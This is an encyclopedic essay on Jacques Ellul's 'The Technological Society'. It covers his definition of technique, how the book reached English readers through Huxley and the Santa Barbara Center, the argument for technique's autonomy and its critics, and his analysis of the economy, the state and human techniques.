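# Jacques Ellul's "The Technological Society": its thesis and its reception

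## What the book is about and how it reached English readers

*The Technological Society* is a work of social theory by the French law professor and sociologist Jacques Ellul (1912–1994). Armand Colin published the original in Paris in 1954 as *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*, roughly "technique, or the stake of the century". Alfred A. Knopf published John Wilkinson's English translation in New York in 1964. Ellul argues that the search for the most efficient method has spread from the workshop to every human activity, including government, schooling and sport. He calls the sum of these methods "technique". In his view, it has become the main force shaping modern society, and it develops by its own laws rather than according to human purposes.

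Ellul lived in Bordeaux for almost all his life. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, a book drawn from 1979 interviews, he described a poor childhood around the docks, with a foreign-born father who thought religion was a set of fairy stories and a devout Protestant mother who never spoke of her faith. As a law student in 1930, he read Marx and found an explanation for his father's unemployment. He became a Protestant within a few years and stayed loyal to both Marx and his faith, but rejected communism. The Vichy government dismissed him from his university post in 1940. According to Matlack's *Confronting the Technological Society* (2014), he then raised sheep in the countryside and helped Jewish families and resistance fighters reach the free zone, often by arranging forged papers. After the war, he taught the history and sociology of institutions at the University of Bordeaux until 1980.

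Ellul mainly took a method from Marx, which was to find the force on which the rest of a society depends and trace its effects everywhere else. *Jacques Ellul and the Technological Society in the 21st Century* (Jerónimo, Garcia and Mitcham, 2013) includes his later explanation. He was certain that a Marx alive in 1940 would "no longer study economics or the capitalist structures but technology", so he studied technique by a method as close as possible to the one Marx used on capital. According to Elwell's *Technique and Control* (2026), Ellul's friend Bernard Charbonneau, a geographer, first pointed him to the subject. Comparing the Soviet and capitalist economies helped to persuade him that ownership was less decisive than Marx had thought. The two systems disagreed about who should own the factories, but both pursued industrial growth whatever the consequences and hurried to develop new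 technical procedures. This comparison is suggestive but hardly conclusive, because two hostile powers may copy each other's industry out of fear, which is a political motive. Ellul still has to show in the rest of the book that technique is the driving force.

### The definition of technique

In a short "Note to the Reader", Ellul defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency ...". The parenthesis limits the efficiency to what is possible at that stage. He excludes the everyday senses of the word, which are machines, technology, and this or that procedure for reaching an end.

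By *totality* Ellul means all methods taken together, from bricklaying to bookkeeping. Elsewhere he calls this an ensemble or a complex. Matlack notes that critics have argued ever since over whether these methods form one thing in any meaningful sense. The definition assumes that they do, and Ellul has to argue for this later in the book.

The phrase *rationally arrived at* excludes whatever people do by custom or by feel. Ellul calls a single act done by a method to get a result a technical operation, and every society has had those. A Stone Age toolmaker who strikes flint so that it splits cleanly is performing one. *La Technique/Technology* (Mitcham, 2024) traces this idea to the palaeoanthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan's studies of early toolmaking. The modern condition, which Ellul calls the technical phenomenon, begins when people apply consciousness and judgment to their methods,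 comparing them deliberately in field after field and adopting the one that performs best. A farmer takes part in it when he chooses his sowing date from the results of field trials instead of sowing when his father did.

Ellul qualifies "absolute efficiency" with a parenthesis about the stage of development. The most efficient method is the best one available at the time, and a better one will displace it. He borrows, in English, the phrase "the one best way" from the American industrial engineer Frederick W. Taylor. "Absolute" still excludes methods that are merely good enough, because they will not satisfy people who know of a better one.

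*Every field* includes medicine, education, administration and entertainment as well as industry. Matlack's present-day example is standardized testing in American public schools. The technique here is the testing itself, even if computers score the papers. Once the tests are in place, teachers, officials and test publishers all work on better ways to meet the standard and stop asking what education is for.

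Ellul wrote the note containing this definition for the American edition and dated it June 1963, nine years after the book itself. Carl Mitcham, an American philosopher of technology, reports in his chapter of the 2013 volume that no French original of the definition exists. Judging by the sense alone, he finds the word "having" slightly misleading and suggests "aiming at" or "aspiring to" absolute efficiency instead. The body of the book supports his reading, since Ellul says there that "the search for greater efficiency" characterizes technical action, a phrase Mitcham quotes in his 2024 talk.

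This word determines how much counts as technique. If technique includes only methods that *have* absolute efficiency, it excludes a slow ministry and a badly designed school test, and there may be rather little of it in the world. Mitcham's reading, which includes methods that *aim at* efficiency, covers both and fits the range of cases Ellul discusses much better. It also means that nobody can refute Ellul just by pointing to waste. But aiming is something people do, so this definition is harder to reconcile with the claim that technique develops regardless of what they want.

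### Technique and the machine

Ellul explains in his opening pages that technique includes more than machinery, so that readers don't mistake the book for an attack on machines. He grants that technique began with the machine, which still represents for him "the ideal toward which technique strives". But the machine by itself fitted badly into the society that first received it. Factories drew crowds into towns that had no room for them, so housing went up around the factories, and planners then laid out streets for heavy traffic. Ellul counts this work of adapting society to the machine as technique, as much as the machine itself. Technique has since spread to activities that may involve no machines, such as vocational guidance or running an office.

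Ellul thinks practical ways of handling and observing the world have usually come before new science and made it possible, so he does not regard technique as applied science. Matlack mentions the telescope and the microscope as examples. The jacket of *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964) described his broader complaint to American buyers as "standardization over spontaneity and means over ends", with "know how" replacing "know why".

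Elwell divides technique into physical technologies, forms of organization such as bureaucracy, and goal-directed ways of thinking. He places Ellul in the tradition of Max Weber, the German sociologist who described modern history as a process of rationalization, and thinks Ellul carried the idea further than anyone. Defining technique this broadly has a drawback. Mitcham, who has read Ellul with sympathy since 1964, complains that engineering hardly appears in any of his books, although engineers devise most of what other people call technology. The omission is surprising because a theory about the growth of methods would be expected to look closely at the people who make them.

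The English title, *The Technological Society*, suggests a book about technology and its place in society, which is a narrower subject than Ellul's *technique*. Elwell explains that Knopf dropped *technique* from the title because the French word does not translate well. Willem Vanderburg, who conducted the interviews in *Perspectives on Our Age*, points out that English speakers know what techniques of public relations are but would be puzzled by "technologies of public relations". Translators have tended to keep "technique" in Ellul's sociological books and to write "technology" in his theological ones, so readers of both find the same concept under two names.

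### From Paris to Santa Barbara

The French press reviewed *La Technique*, but the public took so little notice that a story grew up that the press had ignored it. Mitcham counts ten reviews, most of them in periodicals from the small world of French Protestant intellectual life and one in Germany. But *Le Monde*, a leading national daily, also carried a review on 4 November 1954, "Esope et les techniques", in which the political scientist Maurice Duverger already connected Ellul with the English novelist Aldous Huxley. Jean-Paul Sartre and Albert Camus dominated French literature at the time, and Ellul's book reached only a narrow audience. The original was out of print in France by the time the English translation came out.

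A Spanish translation of *La Technique* appeared in 1960, four years before the English one. English readers who knew Ellul at that point knew him as a theologian. Two of his religious books, *The Presence of the Kingdom* and *The Theological Foundation of Law*, had come out in English in 1951 and 1960 and drawn 23 reviews between them. Mitcham finds that none of the reviewers mentioned his profession as a historian and sociologist, and thinks that ordinarily nobody would have translated *La Technique* into English.

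The book reached English readers because of Huxley, and there are two accounts of how. According to the publisher, Robert Hutchins and Scott Buchanan of the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in Santa Barbara, California (the Center), asked Huxley in 1961 about European works on technology, and he recommended *La Technique*. Hutchins, a former president of the University of Chicago, had founded the Center. Wilkinson, who taught philosophy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, recalled in 1970 that he and some colleagues had begun a reading group on the book in 1959, at Huxley's prompting, and that Hutchins had asked Huxley for a suitable book at about the same time.

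Both versions begin with Huxley recommending the book, and they conflict only over the date of Hutchins's question. Huxley could easily have urged the book on a circle of academics in 1959 and on the Center in 1961. Wilkinson was there, but he was speaking eleven years later. Knopf's statement is closer in time, but the firm had learned of the book through the Center and had no particular reason to know about a professors' reading group. The copyright page of the 1964 edition carries a Library of Congress card number from the 1962 series, so Knopf must have been planning to publish the book two years before it appeared, which fits either version.

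He did little or nothing beyond recommending the book. By Matlack's account, he told Wilkinson that it would become one of the century's best works of social criticism. He did not translate it or write its introduction, and he died in November 1963, before the English translation appeared.

A stronger endorsement from Huxley appears in the editorial introduction to *Jacques Ellul* (Gill, 1984), an interview in the magazine *Christianity Today*. According to the introduction, Huxley said that Ellul "made the case" he had tried to make in *Brave New World*, his 1932 novel about a society of contented servants. This is weak evidence for Huxley's actual words, because the magazine published it more than twenty years after his death and gives no letter, date or witness.

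Huxley's documented views on technology were close to Ellul's, but the two differed on whether anyone need be in charge. Huxley (1962) gave his talk *The Ultimate Revolution* at Berkeley on 20 March of that year, just after a conference in Santa Barbara on technology and its likely effects on society. He warned of techniques that would bring people "actually to love their servitude", among them hypnosis, mind-changing drugs and Pavlovian conditioning. Ellul also wrote about methods that work on people's minds. But Huxley described a "controlling oligarchy" that has always existed and now has better tools, while Ellul's account requires no such group. In the words of the Knopf jacket, life is dehumanized "not by design but by drift". If Huxley did say that Ellul had made his case for him, he understated this difference.

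### What the edition of 1964 added

The Center agreed to support the translation, and Wilkinson joined its staff in 1962. W. H. "Ping" Ferry, one of the Center's officers, helped the work along. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Merton* reports that he was so eager for others to read it that he sent an unpublished manuscript to the Trappist monk and writer Thomas Merton. The Columbia sociologist Robert K. Merton recommended the book to Knopf and wrote the introduction.

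American interest prompted Ellul to make what Mitcham calls a modest revision. Besides the note with the definition, he added a new foreword answering the charge of determinism, and the volume gained an index. The largest addition was a sixth and final chapter, "A Look at the Future", which did not appear in French until a 1990 edition printed it as a postface. A quotation from the English edition therefore may not date from 1954. The definition that most people cite is from 1963, and the famous passage on the year 2000 cannot be earlier than 1960, because it discusses a series of scientists' predictions that the Paris weekly *L'Express* printed that year.

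The chapter opens with the bleak claim that the technical world is nearly complete and that "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". Ellul then examines two remedies that technicians propose. The first is to build instruments that mediate between people and their new surroundings. His best example is the "thinking machine", the computer of the 1950s. He replies that such devices are only techniques of the second degree, since they deal with the effects of technique by adding more of it. The second remedy is to give technique a purpose again by establishing, numerically, what human beings need. Ellul objects that this counts only the needs that can be calculated, leaving out the rest of human life and reducing people to fit the methods that were supposed to serve them.

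Ellul then turns to predictions from *L'Express*, in which American and Soviet scientists, some of them Nobel laureates, foresaw routine voyages to the moon, wholly synthetic food, an end to disease and famine, knowledge passed from "electronic banks" straight into the nervous system, and a ban on natural reproduction in favour of selected human types. Many of these predictions look foolish now. Ellul set aside the engineering and asked how a society would get from 1960 to such a world, and who would make people accept the changes in birth, schooling and work that it required. He could see no means except a totalitarian dictatorship, and he found it disquieting that scientists with so much power had not thought to ask these questions.

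## Why Ellul says technique governs itself

Ellul bases his claim that nobody can check or guide the technical world on an argument in the first two chapters of *The Technological Society*. The argument begins with history because Ellul thinks earlier societies limited the role of their methods and ours does not.

### From technical operation to technical phenomenon

A baker who tests the heat of an oven with her hand is performing a technical operation. Ellul thinks reason and consciousness together turn such work into the technical phenomenon. People use reason to compare methods deliberately, and once everyone is conscious of the gain, people in other trades want it too. The bakery gets a thermometer, and soon the laundry and the hospital do as well. In a passage Mitcham quotes in *La Technique/Technology*, Ellul says this brings what was "tentative, unconscious, and spontaneous" under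 reasoned concepts. Mitcham adds that it also removes the operation from the symbolic life around it.

Ellul dates the general change to the nineteenth century and names five conditions that came together in Europe. Technical experience had built up over a long period. The population was growing. The economy was stable but could still adapt. Society had become "plastic", meaning that old taboos had weakened and that guilds, villages and families no longer bound individuals. In France, he says, the Revolution contributed to this by attacking the guilds and by loosening the family through its laws on divorce and inheritance. Finally, society as a whole, not just a few inventors, clearly intended to exploit technical possibilities everywhere. Ellul gives Marx some of the credit for this intention, because he persuaded workers that technique could liberate them.

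Most of these conditions lie outside technique, so it must have depended at first on law, population and belief. Ellul therefore has to explain how it became independent of them. His best answer concerns plasticity, which Matlack points out is both a condition for technical development and an effect of it. Workers left weakened villages for the cities, and when factories later spread to countries with stronger village life, they disrupted that too. In this case, technique reproduces a condition it needs. But this reasoning is harder to apply to the other conditions, since an economy can collapse and a society's goals can change.

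### The characteristics of modern technique

Matlack counts seven characteristics. The contents page of the English edition also has a heading for "the necessary linking together of techniques", but this is better counted as part of monism than as an eighth characteristic, because it describes how the parts of the whole came to need one another over time.

Ellul discusses *rationality* and *artificiality* only briefly because other scholars had already written so much about them. Rationality appears in the division of labour and in production standards, which replace personal judgment with calculation. Artificiality means that a human-made world subdues or destroys the natural one. Ellul imagines artificial northern lights that would eliminate night.

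*Automatism* is Ellul's claim that people adopt the most efficient method without really choosing it. Once they have measured the competing methods, he thinks, they have no more say over which is best than over whether four is greater than three. The person in charge only registers the measurements and takes the method with the best results. In Ellul's example, when surgeons become able to perform an operation that was once impossible, they do not then decide whether it should exist.

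Ellul uses the term *self-augmentation* for the way technical advances produce further advances without anyone directing the whole. The internal combustion engine made the car and the submarine possible, although its inventors did not have to plan either. The process does not need a genius, because thousands of technicians make small improvements that add up. Ellul's two laws are that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization and that it tends to grow geometrically, because each new method can combine with many existing ones.

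*Monism* is the claim that all techniques form one whole, so people cannot keep the good uses and drop the bad ones. Ellul considers the objection that a man may use his car to travel or to run over his neighbour. He answers that the second is a crime, not a use, since nobody built the car for it. The serious cases are those in which the proper use also does harm. Police methods work best when the police watch everyone, including people who have done nothing. He quotes the French politician Jacques Soustelle's remark on the atomic bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary", and treats it as a motto for all technical development.

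The linking of techniques is easiest to see in the English textile trade. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them. Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and Cartwright's power loom restored the balance. Larger mills then needed new methods of banking, transport and labour management. This is probably the best-supported part of Ellul's case, because each step has an identifiable shortage, people who felt it and an invention that relieved it.

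Ellul uses *universalism* to mean that technique spreads to every country and every field of life. He says this happens through trade and war. A people facing a modern army has a strong reason to acquire the same weapons, along with the factories and schools those weapons require.

These points lead to *autonomy*, the claim that technique develops by its own laws, unconstrained by morality, politics or economics. Ellul finds it first in Frederick Taylor, who treated the industrial plant as a closed organism with its own purposes. Matlack cites automation in industry and the military as perhaps the clearest case. In Ellul's account, people pursued automation because it had become possible and came up with reasons afterwards, although economic or political decisions appear to have driven it. Ellul compares the human being in such a process to a slug dropped into a slot machine, which starts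 the operation without taking part in it.

### The argument in steps

The case for autonomy comes down to four premises:

1. In any field, the most efficient method wins.
2. Each technical advance makes further advances possible.
3. Adopting one technique requires adopting others.
4. No standard from outside, such as a moral rule or a political aim, stops the process.

If all four premises hold, the methods already in use determine what comes next, and what people want makes little difference. The premises about growth and linking explain why techniques multiply, but Ellul needs the premise about efficiency, which is weaker than it looks, to explain the direction of that growth.

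An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a sawmill can cut a year's timber with open saws, which cost €400,000 a year and injure six workers, or with guarded saws, which cost €440,000 and injure two. The open saws are more efficient by cost but less efficient by safety. To rank them, the owner has to put a price *p* on an injury and compare 400,000 + 6*p* with 440,000 + 2*p*. The totals are equal when *p* is €10,000, and the guarded saws have the lower total at any higher price. An engineer cannot find *p* by measuring the saws, however carefully, because it depends on the value the owner or the law places on a worker's safety.

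Ellul's text allows two answers. First, he says that automatism begins once everything has been measured, and he could add that a modern owner gets *p* from an insurer rather than from his conscience. The insurer calculates it from compensation payments and lost days, so the figure comes from another technique. Second, he could say that the dilemma is temporary, because someone will eventually build a saw that costs €390,000 and injures one worker. That saw beats both of the others whatever the value of *p*, so the comparison is like the one between four and three.

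Both answers have some force, but neither removes the choice. Legislators set the compensation that the insurer uses in his calculations, and inventors looked for a saw that was both cheap and safe because somebody wanted both. A weaker version of the premise still holds. Once people have settled what to measure, the method that scores best tends to win. *The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter of Elwell's *Technique and Control*, in effect adopts this version when it describes technique as the most efficient way to attain "organizational goals", which somebody still has to set.

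Historians and sociologists who study the social construction of technology have found the same thing in real inventions. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker describe how different groups saw the early bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and a little dangerous, while women and older riders avoided it because of the danger. Air tyres were first introduced to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at the tyres until riders using them started winning races. For much of this period there was no agreed "best" bicycle that could have won automatically, because the groups wanted different things from a bicycle.

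Ellul could reply that every group wanted a better bicycle and that speed eventually decided which design won. This is a fair defence of the claim that machines generally improve, but it gives up the claim that nobody chooses among them. That choice may matter a good deal to the people who have to live with a machine.

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, adds a practical complaint in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He attacks what he calls technological defeatism, the advice to adapt to technology because nobody can stop it. He criticizes, among others, Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, who believes in autonomous technology as firmly as Ellul does but welcomes it. In a passage Matlack quotes, Kelly compares technology to "a very complex organism that often follows its own urges". Morozov worries that people who believe this will stop arguing over particular designs.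 This criticism applies less well to Ellul, who wanted to alarm his readers into resisting, but a reader who accepts his whole argument for autonomy might reasonably conclude that resistance is pointless.

### Whether the concept is too broad

Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, thought the notion of technique was too broad when he encountered it in a paper Ellul sent to the 1962 Santa Barbara conference. The philosopher Albert Borgmann went further in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), objecting that views like Ellul's use technology to explain everything else but leave technology itself unexplained.

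In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) defends the breadth of Ellul's term. He notes that Webster's dictionary defined "technology" in 1909 as the science of the industrial arts, but by 1961 as all the means by which a people provides itself with material goods. Everyday speech had extended the word further, to organizations and methods. Ellul's *technique* therefore matches what English speakers now mean by "technology", though Winner admits that the phrase "absolute efficiency" may cause difficulties. He also warns that a word that means everything "threatens to mean nothing", and he himself separates apparatus (the devices), technique (the skills and procedures), organization and network. I would count this as half a concession, because Winner evidently needed narrower terms to analyse the subject, even if Ellul's may be the right one for naming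 it.

A more damaging charge is that the thesis is true by definition. If technique consists only of the most efficient methods, then the most efficient method always wins within technique, and this tells us nothing about society. This circularity matters most when people reject a technique. In 1971 the United States Congress stopped paying for a supersonic airliner, after complaints about its noise as well as its cost. Congress seems to have applied a standard other than efficiency. A defender of Ellul could say that the aircraft was inefficient once its noise is counted. But if every refusal can count as a judgment of efficiency, no event could disprove the claim that the most efficient method always wins.

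Ellul insisted that technique was "not a theoretical construct", and he later tried to explain its unity more fully. According to *La Technique/Technology*, he returned to the definition in *Le système technicien* (1977) in response to objections. There he described technology as a system in which a change in one element affects the whole and a change in the whole affects every element, with computers managing the connections. This is an improvement because one can check whether two techniques are connected in this way. A change in railway signalling, for example, may alter freight schedules without affecting dentistry. Where the connections turn out to be weak, people should be able to keep one technique and drop another, contrary to monism.

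### The exchange with Theobald and the charge of determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology fixes the course of society whatever people decide. Ellul gave his fullest answer to a critic on this point in the American weekly *The Nation*. Robert Theobald had reviewed the book there in October 1964 and attributed technical progress to military and economic rivalry between nations and to the race between production and demand. *The Biology of Technique* (1965), Ellul's reply the following May, argued that technique had become independent of such causes. Ellul wrote that it was now humanity's environment, as nature had once been, and that like nature it had its own laws. He concluded that a new economic structure or an easing of international tension would make practically no difference to it.

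Ellul quoted Leroi-Gourhan as writing that techniques behave over time like living species, apparently with an evolutionary force of their own, and tend to escape human control. Ellul said that this was exactly what he had meant, and that technique evolves "independent of external forces or human aims". The comparison supports him less than he supposed. Species evolve without anyone intending it, but not independently of external forces, because their surroundings determine which variants survive. If techniques resemble species, then markets and armies are part of their surroundings, and changing those should change which techniques flourish, which is close to what Theobald had argued.

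Theobald's answer, printed directly after Ellul's piece, accepted that technique had largely acquired an independent character. He attributed people's failure to control it to three pressures: each country has to keep demand and supply in balance, pay for its imports with exports and deter attackers. Under these pressures, he thought, a society could hardly see the long-run effects of its techniques. The sawmill example gave the owner no reason to set *p* low, but trade provides one if he must undercut foreign mills. Ellul's own account of how war spreads technique fits Theobald's explanation at least as well as it fits the claim that technique is autonomous.

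Ellul allowed external causes a limited role. He wrote that they give technical society its "secondary characteristics", and that removing these would leave the main problem untouched. His example was the book's argument that police techniques tend to turn a whole nation into a concentration camp. He pointed out that the last chapter already called this an accidental result that could be expected to disappear. He also denied that he had described "any inexorable process or inevitable doom". He presented the book as a warning about a development that was becoming more probable because people did not understand it.

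Theobald rightly found Ellul's position ambiguous. Ellul wrote that factors inside the technical apparatus determine choices about technique, and do so more rigorously as the apparatus grows more complex. About a page later, he said that people who recognized the danger could still find "the path to a new freedom". Asked who these people might be, he ruled out intellectuals, technicians and politicians because they were too deeply involved, and philosophers and artists because they had no technical standing. He thought change would require a psychological and spiritual revolution in a large group, and he saw no sign that one had begun. Theobald answered that a few wise and brave individuals have always started such movements.

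The historian Christopher Lasch again accused Ellul of determinism in 1970. Ellul had already tried to answer this charge in his foreword to the American edition, where he says that modern people are not more determined than their ancestors, only determined differently. He describes society at the level of large numbers, where individual acts of freedom do not show up, and compares himself to a physician who predicts the likely course of a disease. His forecast could prove wrong if a general war destroyed the technological society, if enough people became aware of the threat and decided to change course, or if God intervened.

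The list shows that Ellul is not a strict determinist, since a strict determinist would not allow for the awakening. It is less useful as a set of tests, because all three events are upheavals and readers cannot use it to judge the forecast by ordinary laws, strikes and cancelled projects. Wilkinson, the translator, offered a different defence in his introduction. He read the book as a phenomenology, a description of the technical state of mind from within, and compared it to Hegel. On this reading, Ellul shows extremely well how the world looks to people who accept only efficiency as a reason. But this defence weakens his argument, because describing how people think does not establish that they could not think otherwise.

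### What Winner keeps

Winner took the phrase "autonomous technology" from Ellul and made it the title of his book. He explains it through Kant, for whom a will is autonomous when it follows laws it gives itself and heteronomous when something outside it rules. To call technology autonomous is to deny that anything outside governs it, including the human will, which one would expect to do so. Winner quotes Ellul's conclusion that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy", and describes this as a one-for-one exchange in which people have lost whatever freedom technology has.

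Winner calls the idea that technology is autonomous "patently bizarre" on its face, and he quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of the arms industry, who held that men "may be captives, but only of other men". Winner grants that such criticism makes a great deal of sense, that his own approach is one-sided, and that similar notions have sometimes accompanied fascist philosophies. He still treats the idea as a clue. He thinks that when so many intelligent people report that technology is out of control, something in the ordinary picture of tools and their users has probably failed, and he wants to find out what.

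One of his findings is what he calls reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. This repairs the weakest part of Ellul's argument. The sawmill's owner does choose a price for an injury, but after some years with the open saws he may come to regard six injuries as normal and set the price accordingly. This does not require technique to have a will or to escape every outside cause. Researchers can also look for reverse adaptation in a particular firm or ministry, and sometimes they will not find it.

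### The other half of the argument

In a 1970 essay for *The Christian Century*, Ellul described his work as a composition in counterpoint, in which he answers his sociological books with theological ones. He paired *The Political Illusion*, on the powerlessness of politics, with *The Politics of God and the Politics of Man*, a study of the Second Book of Kings. The sociology describes a world that cannot free itself, while the theology describes a freedom that comes from God. This division explains why *The Technological Society* offers no remedy, and why the foreword to a work of social science mentions divine intervention. Matlack therefore thinks it superficial to call Ellul a doomsayer based on this book alone.

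In *La Technique/Technology*, Mitcham objects that Ellul moves back and forth between sociology and theology but is ultimately loyal to theology, which may distort the sociology. This is a real risk, because a writer who believes that freedom comes only from outside the world has a motive for describing the world as closed. One would expect that motive to affect the premise that no outside standard stops technique. The premise may still be true, but a reader who does not share Ellul's faith has good reason to ask for evidence of it in each field.

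## How the thesis applies to the economy, the state and human life

Ellul goes through the evidence field by field in chapters 3 to 5, which take up more than half of the English edition. At the start of chapter 3, he writes that facts and statistics "form the background and foundation of my inquiry", but that he does not repeat them because readers can find them in many other books. He calls his method "cursive". He follows "a kind of logic internal to facts and things" and looks for tendencies that very different facts have in common.

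Matlack compares Ellul's account to a trail map, which leaves out most of the landscape so that walkers can see how the hills and rivers relate. The comparison is fair, but walkers can check a map against the ground, while Ellul gives so few figures that his readers have to do most of the checking elsewhere. His chapters are full of examples, but he seldom shows how typical they are. The critic George Lichtheim was too harsh when he complained in 1964 that the book had no factual information in it.

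### The economy

Ellul thinks that technique now shapes the economic relations that Marx treated as fundamental. His argument starts with the cost of equipment. A single owner could afford to equip an early workshop, but could hardly afford to equip a steelworks or a power station. Capital therefore collects in large companies or the state, and Ellul cannot imagine a return to small proprietors without a technical collapse.

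The managers of these large undertakings commit money years ahead, so they need to know what people will buy and which materials will be available. They find out through what Ellul calls *techniques of observation*, which include statistics, accounting, opinion surveys and mathematical models of the economy. Managers and officials then use *techniques of action* to try to change what they have observed. These include norms, which fix the standard for a product or a job, and plans, which set targets for an industry or a whole country. Observation leads to action because officials who can foresee a shortage find it hard to justify doing nothing about it.

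Plans also tend to grow. If a government sets a target only for steel, the mills still need coal, the mines need railway wagons and the miners need houses, and a failure in any of these can make it miss the target. The planners therefore have a reason to bring each of them into the plan, and then to penalize whoever fails to deliver. When Ellul was writing, France was trying a milder form of planning, in which officials negotiated targets with industry and steered credit towards them. He doubted that planning could stay so mild, because firms may not meet a target they are free to ignore.

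The classical economists built their theories around *homo economicus*, an imaginary person who only works, buys and calculates. In Ellul's view, the technical economy is turning real people into this simplified creature. It depends on them to produce at a steady rate and to buy what the factories make, and it leaves little room for anything else they might be. The French economist Jean Fourastié, whom Ellul discusses in this chapter, had called the growth in output the great hope of the century because it reduced the hours of labour that ordinary goods required. Ellul is more concerned with what sort of person the search for these goods produces, which Fourastié's figures could not show.

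Ellul's forecast of ever more central planning has fared badly. China began to free farming and prices from its plan after 1978, Soviet planning ended with the Soviet Union in 1991, and France closed its planning commission in 2006. The economist Friedrich Hayek had explained in 1945 why planners might fail. He thought no central office could collect all the local knowledge about needs and shortages that prices convey.

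A defender can answer that planning moved elsewhere. Supermarket chains plan orders months ahead, and central bankers set interest rates using models that few voters could follow. This fits Ellul's observation, highlighted by Matlack, that politicians in democracies increasingly settle financial questions by consulting experts whom hardly anyone challenges. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, Ellul granted that capitalism still existed but said that power now belonged to technique rather than capital. On that view, the Soviet collapse in 1991 was the defeat of one technical system by another.

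If markets won because they were more efficient, then the most efficient method did win, which fits Ellul's theory, but he had forecast the wrong winner. He knew both systems well and still could not tell which was more efficient, so the principle is not much use for prediction.

Ellul's point about concentration has held up better. In the preface to *Technique and Control*, Elwell cites a series of studies on the spread of large formal organizations in government, business and charity since the nineteenth century. But Elwell's list of examples includes Greenpeace, which uses professional campaign methods to stop other organizations' projects. More organizations may well mean more technique in Ellul's sense, but they do not all push society in the same direction.

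### The state

States have long had their own techniques for collecting taxes, running armies and holding trials. Ellul thinks the modern change came when states took over methods that private people had developed. Churches and charities, for example, ran schools and poor relief, and companies built railways. When such a method grows until it affects the whole population or costs more than a private body can pay, the state takes over the method and its specialists. A ministry that employs enough of these specialists begins to resemble a large firm, and its officials judge the ministry by its output.

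Ellul then explains how these technicians gain power at the politicians' expense. Suppose a minister asks engineers how to protect a valley from floods. They compare several dams and recommend the one that protects the most houses for the money. The minister can choose another, but if it fails he will have to explain why he ignored the experts, so he approves their choice. Ellul concludes that the real decision took place during the preparatory work. He had served on the Bordeaux city council for less than a year after the war, and Matlack quotes the lesson he drew from it, that "the politician is powerless against government bureaucracy".

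Just as somebody set the price of an injury at the sawmill, somebody chose to rank the dams by houses protected rather than farmland lost. The minister could have made that choice. Ellul is probably right that ministers often leave it to their staff, but a parliament can break this habit by asking about the measure as well as the result.

Ellul taught law, and he thinks the same thing has happened to it. Justice is hard to define and harder to administer, while officials can organize order and security. Lawyers therefore refine the rules until courts can apply them quickly and uniformly, and justice gradually stops being the law's purpose.

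He also argues that political doctrine gives way to whatever works, and that politicians who once used doctrine to decide what to do now use it to justify what the technicians have already done. Lenin, for example, attacked Taylor's system before the war as a way of enslaving workers to machines, but in 1918 he told Soviet industry to try it. Soviet biology is a counterexample. Stalin's government backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics on ideological grounds, and in 1948 it suppressed the subject. Lysenko kept his influence until the mid-1960s, although breeders abroad were using genetics to raise harvests. Doctrine arguably gave way in the end, but by then the delay had ruined many careers and much research.

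Ellul argues that dictatorship suits technique because a dictator can apply the most efficient method without waiting for courts, elections or public opinion. But he regards torture and terror as largely wasted effort. He thinks a state can become totalitarian without having or wanting a totalitarian doctrine, by organizing more and more of its citizens' lives. Matlack adds the still relevant example of surveillance, which works best when people do not notice it or have grown used to it.

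Ellul argues that democracies facing a rival that has mobilized everything imitate it to avoid defeat. The world wars support him, since the democracies adopted censorship, propaganda and economic controls, but they later gave up many of these measures. Britain abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952 and ended food rationing in 1954, the year *La Technique* appeared. It kept other wartime methods, including the deduction of income tax from wages before workers receive them. The pressure to imitate was real, but it depended on the war, and Ellul's argument holds only if the pressure continues in peacetime.

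### Human techniques

Ellul uses the term "human techniques" for methods that people apply to other people, such as schooling, propaganda, vocational guidance, sport and medicine. He begins with the strain that modern life puts on people. In his account, human beings used to work with their muscles and eat when they were hungry, but now they sit at desks for eight hours, eat by the clock and live among stone and metal. They become tired and nervous, and their tiredness leads to mistakes. Employers and officials therefore come to see human limits as limits on efficiency, and they call in psychologists, teachers and doctors.

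Most of these specialists sincerely want to help, and often they do. In Ellul's view, this is why the process is so effective. Once people can bear the conditions, nobody has to change them, and managers can raise the pace again. The new strain then creates work for more specialists.

In vocational guidance, a counsellor tests young people and advises them on a career, with the declared aim of matching each one to suitable work. Ellul objects that the counsellor must also match them to the jobs that exist, and that the available jobs matter more as the economy becomes more organized.

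This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose 400 pupils leave school in a town with openings for 300 fitters and 100 clerks. The counsellor tests them all for clerical aptitude, advises the top 100 to become clerks and tells the others that they are better suited to the workshop. If the town had needed 200 clerks, the counsellor would have advised the top 200 to take office jobs. The pupil who came 150th would then have been told to become a clerk instead of a fitter, with the same score.

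If that pupil becomes a fitter and is unhappy, an expert has already told him that the work suits him. Matching him to the job removes resistance, because he may well decide that the fault is his own and go back for more advice instead of complaining to the foreman. Matlack reports that Ellul spent years working with juvenile delinquents and tried to persuade police and officials that maladjustment often came from flaws in society rather than in the individual.

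Guidance also gives people choices, which counts against Ellul's argument. A labourer's daughter who comes 40th on the test may get an office job that would otherwise have gone to the shopkeeper's son. Adaptation did not end resistance either. In May 1968, fourteen years after the book came out, students who had come through the modern schools started a revolt, and millions of French workers went on strike. Ellul would have been safer claiming that these methods weaken resistance in ordinary times.

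Propaganda goes further than guidance because it works on people who have not asked for advice. Ellul describes it as combining mechanical techniques, such as radio and film, with psychological ones for identifying which feelings to arouse. Elwell thinks this part of the theory matters most today. He calls propaganda "arguably the most serious threat to personal autonomy and democratic governance", and counts advertising and public relations as forms of it.

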